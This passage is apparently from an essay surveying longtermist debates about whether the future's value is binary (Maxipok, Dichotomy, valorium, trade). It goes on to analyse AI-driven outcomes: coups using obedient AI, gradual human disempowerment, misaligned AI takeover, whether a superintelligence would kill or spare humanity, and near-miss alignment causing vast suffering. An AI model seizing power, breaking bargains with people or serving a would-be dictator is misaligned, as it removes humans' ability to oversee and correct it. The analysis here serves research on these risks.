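Dichotomy supports Maxipok only if people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. MacAskill and Assadi grant both assumptions. The world-government example suggests that "very small" has to be interpreted strictly. Futures worth 0.95 and 1 both seem to belong to the upper cluster, yet the difference between them outweighs a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. If people can change the risk of catastrophe by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the upper cluster has to be even narrower for Maxipok to be safe to follow.

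### Distributions with the same mean

Grilo (2022), in *How binary is longterm value?*, used beta distributions to illustrate the possible shapes. These are distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Grilo set α and β equal, which makes the mean 0.5, to match Ord's guess that humanity has a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future. As α and β fall towards 0, probability moves from the middle to the two ends.

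| Distribution | Value between 0.1 and 0.9 | Value of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 94% | 3% |
| Beta(1, 1), an even spread | 80% | 10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 59% | 20% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 19% | 41% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 2% | 49% |

Every row has the same mean and the same 50% chance of a mostly-great future, but the chance of a near-best future ranges from 3% to 49%. For simplicity, Grilo left futures worse than extinction out of all these distributions.

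William Kiely replied to Grilo that he thinks the true distribution is roughly binary because value could span so many orders of magnitude. He estimates that the best future would support the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ happy lives per century. He gives a lot of weight both to economies near the maximum size and to economies that are tiny by comparison, but much less to anything in between. Grilo answered that a smooth distribution can also span many orders of magnitude, such as a lognormal with a median near 10¹⁵ and a 95th percentile around 10⁴².

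On the value scale, however, Grilo's example looks much like Kiely's forecast. If 10⁴² counts as 1, about 94% of the distribution lies below 0.1, about 5% lies above 0.9, and 0.6% lies in between. An outcome halfway up in orders of magnitude is practically zero on a linear scale. This result depends on value growing in proportion to the economy, an assumption Kiely calls highly dubious.

### Whether good societies converge

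Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time, which would be a reason to expect two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or doesn't.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. The dictator might learn what is valuable but not be motivated to pursue it. If moral beliefs do motivate people, the dictator might avoid learning anything that would change their goals. Competition between societies would not push a dictator without rivals towards any particular outcome. Even without a dictator, people who understood these competitive pressures could coordinate to resist them.

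A more detailed argument for convergence is that very rich people might spend most of their money on doing good even if they care about it only slightly, because self-interested desires are fairly cheap to satisfy and there is always more good to do. Suppose someone gets utility ln(*x*) from spending *x* dollars on themselves and *y*/1,000,000 from spending *y* dollars on others. They would spend their first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on others, so with a billion dollars they would give away 99.9%.

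The argument establishes that a growing share of spending goes to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and these need not be moral. Some people might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies or be richer than their rivals. Others might pursue a mistaken moral or religious goal, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also look at how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence, and it is weaker still if some billionaires are saving to give later.

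People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement will last, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences will both want to cure diseases. Once nobody is ill and technology can reshape minds, the first may want undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. More reflection could also widen the gap, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get farther apart as they walk.

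The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are weaker evidence that moral views improve over time than they seem. People judge past societies by modern values, so history would seem to lead towards those values whatever they were. Much of the progress also came from groups who protested against their own mistreatment. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot protest, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

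Superintelligent advisers might remove factual errors and bad reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the correct view may be so alien that people refuse to act on it. If there aren't, people who begin with different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same view. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would agree on what to pursue only if they picked the same experience as the best from a vast range that nobody has yet had.

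This reasoning also counts against the common belief that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection while AI systems would not. If some feature of the world would lead all humans to one precise view, it might well lead AI systems there too. Without such a feature, humans would probably disagree among themselves. But this conclusion depends on a mostly-great future being a narrow target. On an easygoing view, the preferences that humans already share might be enough to reach one.

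Zach Stein-Perlman is far more optimistic. In the discussion under Grilo's question, he linked to his argument that there is a substantial chance of a future at least 99% as good as the best, with almost all the remaining probability on futures whose value is near zero. Charlie Guthmann objected that the right values would have to prevail throughout the region of space a civilisation could reach, and that the civilisation would have to act before about 1% of the available time had passed. Stein-Perlman replied that he expects strong coordination and, on an astronomical timescale, fast action. He did not explain there why the civilisation would coordinate on the right values.

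### A low ceiling on value

A low ceiling on value would also produce two clusters, since almost any civilisation that lasted would get close to it. But the ceiling would have to fall within a fairly small range. Many civilisations would never get near it if it were too high, and there would be little to gain from surviving if the present world were already close to it.

A harder problem is that suffering has no obvious limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilisation that will use all the resources of its solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A gamble would either end the civilisation painlessly before the suffering began or make the hell ten times as large. They find it fairly plausible that the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, which implies that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad. If so, the distribution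 has a long negative tail instead of a cluster near zero, and making a terrible future less terrible could be more important than preventing extinction.

### The best uses of resources

The third argument for Dichotomy, which requires neither convergence nor a ceiling, rests on the assumption that one use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use valorium in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper. For someone who values only pleasure, it might be whatever physical system produces the most pleasure per joule. Under this assumption, a civilisation's value is near 1 if it makes valorium everywhere and near 0 if it makes anything else.

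Under their precise test, the argument's premise holds if the average value of the best uses of resources is more than a thousand times that of the other likely uses with positive value. Showing that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough, because people may aim for the valuable ones, as engineers do when they design aeroplanes.

Some evidence comes from people who say their best experiences were incomparably better than the rest. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Respondents may not have meant "twice as intense" literally, but if they did, their answers imply an extremely unequal distribution. If the share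 of experiences above intensity *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), the chance that the most intense experience is at least twice as intense as the second is 2^(−α). A chance of 50% means α is 1, and the average intensity is then infinite unless intensity has an upper limit.

Some evidence from psychophysics points the other way. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that the intensity of pleasant feelings does too. Both patterns could hold at once if pleasures of the same kind differ little but different kinds of pleasure differ enormously. For example, holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be far better than eating ice cream.

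MacAskill and Assadi also consider a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and three days of the best possible experience, with nothing good or bad for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so people who prefer the first option seem to believe that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. They may be unable to imagine how good it could be, because humans did not evolve to reach the greatest happiness physically possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by dying, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. That may be why humans feel terrible pain more easily than great joy. Other kinds of minds might not have this limitation.

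MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about valorium, which seems right. The evidence compares human experiences with one another, but the claim is about how efficiently unknown civilisations will turn resources into value. If something other than experience matters, such as the appreciation of beauty, it is even less clear how anyone would measure a thousandfold difference.

### Divided resources, trade and threats

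Even if valorium exists, a civilisation might devote only some of its resources to it. If every other use is a thousandth as good, a future that devotes 30% of its resources to valorium is worth just over 0.30. Different nations, ideologies or AI systems might control different regions of space, and individuals might split their resources between moral and selfish ends. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that holds a star system could probably defend it against much stronger attackers because of the enormous distances between stars. The first division of space might therefore last indefinitely, and a small change in who gets what could permanently change the value of the future by a small amount.

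How much this raises the probability of intermediate outcomes depends on the number of groups and how independent they are. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of using its territory in the best way and otherwise produces almost nothing. With one group, the future is worth either almost 0 or 1. With ten independent groups of equal size, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, which makes the future worth 0.1 or more, but almost no chance that nine or more do. With a thousand such groups, the value is almost certain to lie between 0.07 and 0.13. One commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that in this last case surviving futures would all be about equally good, so avoiding extinction would matter most. But the upper cluster would be near 0.1, and anything that raised every group's chance of success from 10% to 20% would move the cluster to about 0.2, whereas under Dichotomy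 no action can move it.

A short essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, applies a similar idea to AI. It disputes a simplified story in which a powerful AI arrives suddenly and either kills everyone or, if people have solved alignment, brings about something close to utopia. The essay predicts more gradual progress, uneven abilities and a compromise among many parties, including AI systems that people can trade with. It gives little argument for these predictions, so it is more useful as an account of what a forecast of intermediate outcomes assumes than as evidence for one.

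Trade could greatly raise the value of a future divided among groups with different values. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly all they want. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society with both. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of compromise the most realistic path to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures qualifies as mostly great.

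The gains from trade shrink if several groups each want as many resources as possible for a highly specific purpose. Each group will then achieve little more than its own share allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose desires keep growing with resources. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, their share would be 1%. Without gains from trade, the future would then be worth about 0.01 on a linear view, even if all the altruists agreed on what was best.

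Threats could cancel the gains from trade. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If groups carry out even a small share of such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future is likely only on a view that subtracts bads from goods before capping the total and doesn't weight bads much more heavily than goods. If some system prevents threats, trade works well on all the bounded views they consider and falls short only on the linear views. Trade also fails if very few people hold power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most.

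In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after seeing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then came down slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. These are personal judgements that neither he nor Moorhouse calculates from a model.

### Averaging over uncertainty

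MacAskill and Assadi also use uncertainty to argue against Dichotomy. Someone who is unsure whether the distribution has two clusters or a continuous spread should average the possibilities, which leaves some probability in the middle. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% credence to two equal clusters at 0 and 1 and 50% to an even spread. The averaged probability of an outcome between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 40%. If the forecaster instead gave 90% credence to the two clusters, that probability would be only 8%, and Dichotomy would still be roughly true.

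They admit that the simple version of this argument is flawed because it assumes the best future is worth the same under both hypotheses. Suppose the best futures are worth a thousand times as much under the two-cluster hypothesis. On a common scale, the even spread then runs only from 0 to 0.001. Averaging the two distributions puts 75% of the probability at or near 0 and 25% at 1, with nothing in between.

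Whether the stakes differ in this way depends on how one compares value across moral views. A low ceiling doesn't make the best futures better on any of the five methods that MacAskill and Assadi consider. Someone who expects convergence might object that if people failed to converge, there would be no moral facts and therefore less at stake. MacAskill and Assadi reply that moral facts could exist and people could still ignore them.

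The possibility of valorium is a bigger problem. Two of the methods, which closely match the two that MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer in *No Easy Eutopia*, imply that the best futures are much better if valorium exists. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who accepts it should also consider a view on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand times as good as typical uses, and another on which it is ten billion times as good. Unless credence in these views falls as fast as their stakes rise, the most extreme view always dominates and the expected value is no longer finite.

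That is a serious objection to the two methods. Someone who accepts it should also give less weight to the methods as a reason to prefer ambitious options over cautious ones.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill summarises the distribution with two figures, Surviving and Flourishing, which correspond to *P* and *K* in the impact formula. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. His example figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own view. If failure to survive is worth 0, these figures give the future an expected value of 0.08.

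Raising Surviving to 100% would add 0.02, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. If Surviving is *S* and Flourishing is *F*, the ratio of the second gain to the first is *S*(1 − *F*)/((1 − *S*)*F*). It reaches 361 if Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. If Dichotomy were true and Flourishing were 90%, with Surviving still at 80%, the ratio would fall to about 0.44 and survival would be the larger problem.

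These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody expects to do. On MacAskill's figures, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival, but it may be much harder than modestly reducing those risks. He thinks the strongest argument against prioritizing Flourishing is that people may not be able to improve it.

He also notes that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated, so it may be worth less once saved. Suppose an intervention raises Surviving from 80% to 81%, but the futures it saves are worth half the average. The existential impact is 0.01*K*, because the formula uses the old average for the saved futures. The average value of surviving futures falls slightly, which gives a trajectory impact of −0.005*K* and halves the total benefit.

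### Replies in defence of the rule

One defence of Maxipok that does not rely on Dichotomy is that the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values may all fade eventually, so that only extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would instead support maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI civilisation that had replaced humans would count, so preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

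They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking their goals against stored versions. In a 2026 forum comment, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He would give a lower figure than the second for events whose effects are predictably good or bad, which are the ones people could usefully try to influence.

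Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objected that it makes little sense to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic. Heuristics sometimes give the wrong answer, and should be judged by how often they do better than the alternatives. By this standard, the world-government case is only one failure. MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest measures such as expiry clauses in major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Cotton-Barratt replied that they had not shown that pursuing such measures would do more good in expectation than following Maxipok.

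Another commenter defended the rule by arguing that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

Cotton-Barratt finds the strict form of Dichotomy implausible but has more sympathy for a weaker one. He suggests that most lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. He accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If such exceptions are rare, much of what MacAskill calls work on Flourishing is existential risk reduction.

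In the discussion under Grilo's question, Stefan Schubert argued that even if value is binary, it doesn't follow that efforts to change values have little effect. For example, if a civilisation had to settle space to reach the upper cluster, persuading people to do so could move it from the lower cluster to the upper one.

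## What partly successful alignment could leave

The probability of outcomes between extinction and the best feasible future depends on whether and how AI could plausibly lead to them. AI might obey only a few people. People might lose their influence even though no AI system rebels. A misaligned AI might take over but let people live. An AI with nearly human values might keep minds in existence but get something about them badly wrong.

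### Five worlds and five ways to fail

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sketch five futures without assigning probabilities to them.

| World | How far AI gets | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, perhaps because costs rise too fast | Limited effects, good and bad |
| Futurama | A revolution as large as the industrial one, with AI still a tool | Less poverty, better access to health care and education |
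| AI-Dystopia | The same technology as in Futurama | Mass surveillance, mass unemployment and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | Self-improving systems far beyond humans | Unlimited abundance under benevolent AI |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving systems far beyond humans | Extinction |

Aaronson and Barak's two worlds with superintelligence, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, are the best and worst for people, so their scheme has no intermediate outcome for the most powerful AI. They chose extreme cases deliberately and accept that the real future may be a mixture. They also note that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. In the comments, Isaac Grosof objected that the scheme distinguishes Singularia from Paperclipalypse by how AI treats humans, whereas he cares whether anybody, human or not, has a joyful life. A flourishing AI civilisation that had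 replaced humanity would be a Paperclipalypse under their distinction but a Singularia under his.

Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* covers more of the outcomes between catastrophe and the best future. Barak supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and looks for the cause. Four of his five families of scenarios are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states. He calls the fifth a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine and no single one is to blame. He expects AI to go well on balance, but guesses that if it goes badly, this is how it will happen.

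In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Companies then reserve scarce computing power for their most profitable clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models, and the United States and China each develop AI in secret. Finally, one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. None of the earlier steps is a catastrophe in itself.

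Barak's families overlap, so their probabilities need not sum to 1. Most of them are also causes, and the same cause can lead to outcomes of very different value. A hot mess, for example, could end in a permanent dictatorship or in a war from which civilisation recovers.

### AI that obeys a few people

A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials, police and soldiers who will carry out its orders. Aaronson and Barak point out that AI could take away people's ability to refuse or subvert those orders. In a later essay, Barak imagines a data centre full of AI tax agents that never leak documents, report wrongdoing or resign when a government sends them after its enemies. These systems would be well aligned with whoever gave them orders, so better technical control of AI could make such persecution more likely.

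Barak gives several reasons to take the danger seriously. Lawmakers wrote the limits on government power without AI in mind. In the United States, Congress and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch, and may be unable to check an executive that uses AI to act faster. A few people with exclusive access to the best models could also gain a large advantage over everyone else. He worries less about economic inequality alone, because he expects voters in a working democracy to force the government to respond if AI causes widespread hardship.

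One proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help with power grabs. Barak expects this to fail. A model running on a classified network has no access to the news or to people outside it, so it may lack the information to recognize that its task is part of a coup. Military users will also want systems that follow clear rules, which creates pressure to remove refusals. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens their own strong AI to monitor the government.

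However, a human coup might not leave humans in charge. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. Misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If this is right, some of the probability a forecaster assigns to human dictatorship belongs to AI takeover. The comment also notes that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

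It isn't obvious whether AI takeover or human takeover would be worse. In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and kind. Developers can also monitor AI systems much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson therefore expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

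The average is the wrong comparison, though, because the AI systems and people that seize power won't be typical. Suppose moral quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 among future AI systems, whose values are much more uncertain. If both distributions are normal and only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. In this example, the AI systems that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

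Davidson gives this effect some weight but thinks a cut-off on moral quality misdescribes it. In his view, whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects law, property and human authority, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. If respect for authority were unrelated to the quality of those goals, the averages in the example would stay at 0 for humans and 1 for AI. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often training that fails to make AI obedient also fails to give it good values.

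People who seize power are also likely to be more ruthless and self-obsessed than average, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks AI systems are less likely to have these traits. But a dictator whose position was secure would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

His case is weakest where it extrapolates from AI systems of early 2025. He acknowledges that future systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and might waste large parts of the future. A commenter on the *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* forum post recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither judgement has firmer evidence behind it than the behaviour of present AI systems and what is known about human beings.

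### Losing influence without a rebellion

People might also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and decisions. AI could remove that need. Once companies replace their workers, people lose their wages and bargaining power. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. Culture may change too, as AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. These changes can reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence, governments set the rules of the economy, and culture affects what people are willing to accept.

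People could become richer while losing power. Suppose people and AI-run organisations that serve nobody each control half of all wealth. If people's wealth grows by 8% a year and the organisations' wealth by 10%, people will be about 2,200 times as rich after a century but will own only 14% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of power from an absolute one, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

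*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation. It proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1. A low score at one moment doesn't make the loss permanent, since people might still have a realistic way to regain influence. By this test, a society that had handed most decisions to AI but could take them back would not yet have suffered a catastrophe.

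The process could happen with obedient AI systems. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that civilisation might head for outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake, even if developers can align AI with particular people or groups. An early stage could involve people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, considers teams of people and AI that are more efficient than people working alone but whose work systematically departs from human values. If these teams outcompete others, important work will increasingly depart from those values too.

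In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that the argument for economic disempowerment leaves out capital. Even if nobody earns a wage, people will by default own the companies and machines, and AI can invest the profits for them. If AI systems earn income themselves, governments can tax it. People with money will still determine which cultural products succeed. These arguments don't show that people who own little would keep power, but they suggest that a small group of humans would end up with it, rather than no humans at all.

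That small group would be hard to disempower. Davidson questions how competition could drive the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies to give up control if aligned advisers were warning them of the danger. There would be few of them, and they would have strong reasons to coordinate. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

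Whether gradual disempowerment is plausible with aligned AI depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants, most systems will serve companies and states, which may be much less aligned with people than they appear. If it means that AI serves humanity's considered interests, gradual disempowerment seems much less plausible. Davidson also constructs a more convincing version of the argument, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete. People who let AI pursue its own worthless projects gain an advantage over those who don't, then adopt beliefs that justify their behaviour, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI ought to succeed humanity.

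Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection that the gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens each problem but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. He calls a social break caused by the expectation of such systems a "social singularity".

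This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the resistance doesn't necessarily lead to a better result. In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, public anger and sudden government restrictions help cause the disaster. So if Jedlička's argument lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment, some of the difference may belong to war or dictatorship.

### Survivors of an AI takeover

Much of the literature on AI takeover argues that AI systems could gain vast power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this doesn't show that humans would lose theirs. Even if humans did lose all their power, they might still survive.

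In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence would have several reasons to kill people. One is that it could use their matter for something else. Another is that people who could build one superintelligence might build a second, which could be a real threat to the first. Taking people apart would probably be easier than securing everything against such a rival. To the objection that people haven't killed all the cows, he replies that the horse population fell sharply after the car was invented, and that people don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful to them than a cow.

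A reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI might gain something from killing people, but very little. It could grow slightly faster by burning the biosphere for energy, for example, but that would hardly matter to a civilisation spread across the stars. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Because the AI would have so little to gain or lose, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide whether it killed people.

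For a weak AI, however, killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, so the fight for control may be more dangerous than what comes after it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely. Another comment puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

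In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that an AI would spare Earth because doing so would take little of its energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy to let sunlight reach Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford to.

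The comparison shows that the AI would need a reason to help humanity, even if helping took few of its resources. But it doesn't show that the AI would have no such reason. Billionaires ignore most requests for money, yet many of them give substantial sums to causes they care about. Humanity would also stand out to the AI much more than one stranger among billions does to a billionaire, because humanity built the AI and lives on the planet in question.

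One possible reason is that the AI is slightly kind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*. A critic in the same discussion replied that the human values an AI might inherit range from Buddha's to Stalin's, so a little human kindness is weak evidence of how it would treat people in general. The AI might also have other preferences about humans that outweigh its kindness. For example, it might be kind enough to want humans to exist but prefer to alter them.

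A new AI might also spare people in exchange for something it wanted, such as labour, factories or an end to their resistance. But the AI would not give up more for peace than it would lose by getting rid of them, and it would lose less as it grew stronger. A bargain would therefore protect people only if the AI kept its promises after it no longer had to. Even without a bargain, the AI might keep people alive to study them, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it exterminated them.

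Barak proposed a related reason in an exchange with Yudkowsky under *Five Worlds of AI*. He expects even very intelligent systems to be bad at predicting the far future, so destroying a species that might later prove useful would be unwise. Humans have also become more concerned over time with preserving other species. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could have thousands of different desires and still want nothing that includes happy humans. Even if most of those desires were easy to satisfy, the few others could require using every nearby galaxy. Barak's reason gives an AI an incentive to keep some humans, or perhaps only the information needed to recreate them, but not to let them live well.

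A small share could still be enormous by present standards. If an AI left people a trillionth of the 10²² or so star systems within reach, they would have ten billion. On a linear view, even perfect use of that share would make the future worth only 10⁻¹². On an easygoing view, one happy star system may be worth more than 0.5. Two forecasters who both expect an AI to take over and let people flourish in a small part of the galaxy could therefore report different outcomes, one a near-total loss and the other a mostly-great future.

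### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but differ in an important way. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* that such an AI could be worse than one with completely alien goals. An AI with nearly human goals would have a reason to create vast numbers of minds, while one whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create any, except perhaps as tools. If the first AI were mistaken about what makes those minds' lives good, it could cause suffering on a vast scale. For example, it might value the existence of conscious beings but not care how they feel.

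An article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment, recommends keeping an advanced AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than extinction, so that no small error can turn one into the other. For example, if an AI contained a complete description of human values and tried to maximise them, a single wrong sign would make it minimise them instead. An AI built for one limited task, without such a description, could not fail in this way. It might still kill everybody, so the precaution could reduce the worst risk without making the AI safe.

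Some near misses would be no worse than extinction. Yudkowsky describes an AI without boredom that repeats one excellent experience forever. In his view, this would lose nearly all attainable value, but it wouldn't involve torturing anyone. Avoiding suffering is among the most widely shared human values, so an AI that learned most human values would probably learn that one. Terrible outcomes seem to require more specific errors, such as a reversed sign in the AI's objective or a failure to recognise that some digital minds can suffer.

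A future could be worse than extinction even with no people alive in it. If AI systems compete for resources after humanity is gone, some of them may be able to suffer. Competition might reproduce something like the evolutionary pressures that gave animals pleasure and pain. But systems that can already reason about their own survival and modify themselves might not need such feelings.

Alignment research could reduce expected value if it makes a near miss more likely. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A research programme lowers the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, adding eight to the probability of the best feasible future and two to that of a near miss worth *v*. The change in expected value is 0.08 + 0.02*v*, which is positive only if *v* is above −4. The programme is therefore beneficial in expectation if the near miss would be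 mildly unpleasant, but harmful if it is worth −10. The result could change if the programme also made other near misses less likely.

### What human survival would be evidence of

Some people think that if humans are still alive long after superintelligence arrives, the AI will probably be only partly aligned. It would be aligned enough to keep people alive but would lock them out of some important part of what they value. Those who hold this view think very few possible AIs would be fully aligned and more would be partly aligned, because human values have many parts and losing one or two could be enough to make life bad.

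The opposing argument is that most failures of alignment kill everybody, so survival is strong evidence that alignment succeeded. Bayes' rule shows when each side is right. Let A mean that the AI is aligned, M that it is misaligned, and S that people survive. Then

P(M | S) = P(S | M)P(M) / [P(S | M)P(M) + P(S | A)P(A)].

Suppose people are certain to survive if AI is aligned and have a 5% chance of surviving if it isn't. If alignment had a 10% chance of success, the probability that AI is misaligned, given that people survive, is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or about 31%. If alignment had only a 1% chance, that probability is 0.0495/(0.0495 + 0.01), or about 83%. Given survival, aligned and misaligned AI are equally likely when the chance of alignment is just under 4.8%.

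| Chance of alignment | 5% survive misalignment | 20% survive misalignment | 50% survive misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 82% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |

Each entry is the probability of misalignment given that people survive. The two sides can therefore agree on the rule and on how deadly misalignment is, and still reach opposite conclusions because one considers full alignment extremely unlikely.

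The definition of survival matters as much. If Redwood Research is right that a takeover would probably leave some people alive, the chance that somebody survives misalignment is well above 50%. Even if alignment had a 50% chance beforehand, survivors would still have to put the chance of misalignment at one in three or more. The chance that most people survive misalignment could be much lower, in which case the survival of most people would be much better evidence of alignment.

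People could also survive a misaligned AI that isn't a near miss, such as one with alien goals that leaves people on Earth alone. If a third of the cases where people survive misaligned AI were near misses, the 31% in the first example would imply only about a 10% chance of a near miss.

Alignment doesn't guarantee a good future either. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned in one sense, but the assumption that everyone survives may then fail. An AI that serves ordinary people could also help them hold on to their mistakes. Many people avoid reflection that might threaten their beliefs, because those beliefs bring them status within a group. They might even ask AI to make their beliefs permanent as a sign of loyalty. This is a reason to doubt the optimistic view that most bad values come from errors about facts or moral reasoning, which people will correct when they have time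 to reflect.

### Whether partial alignment would last

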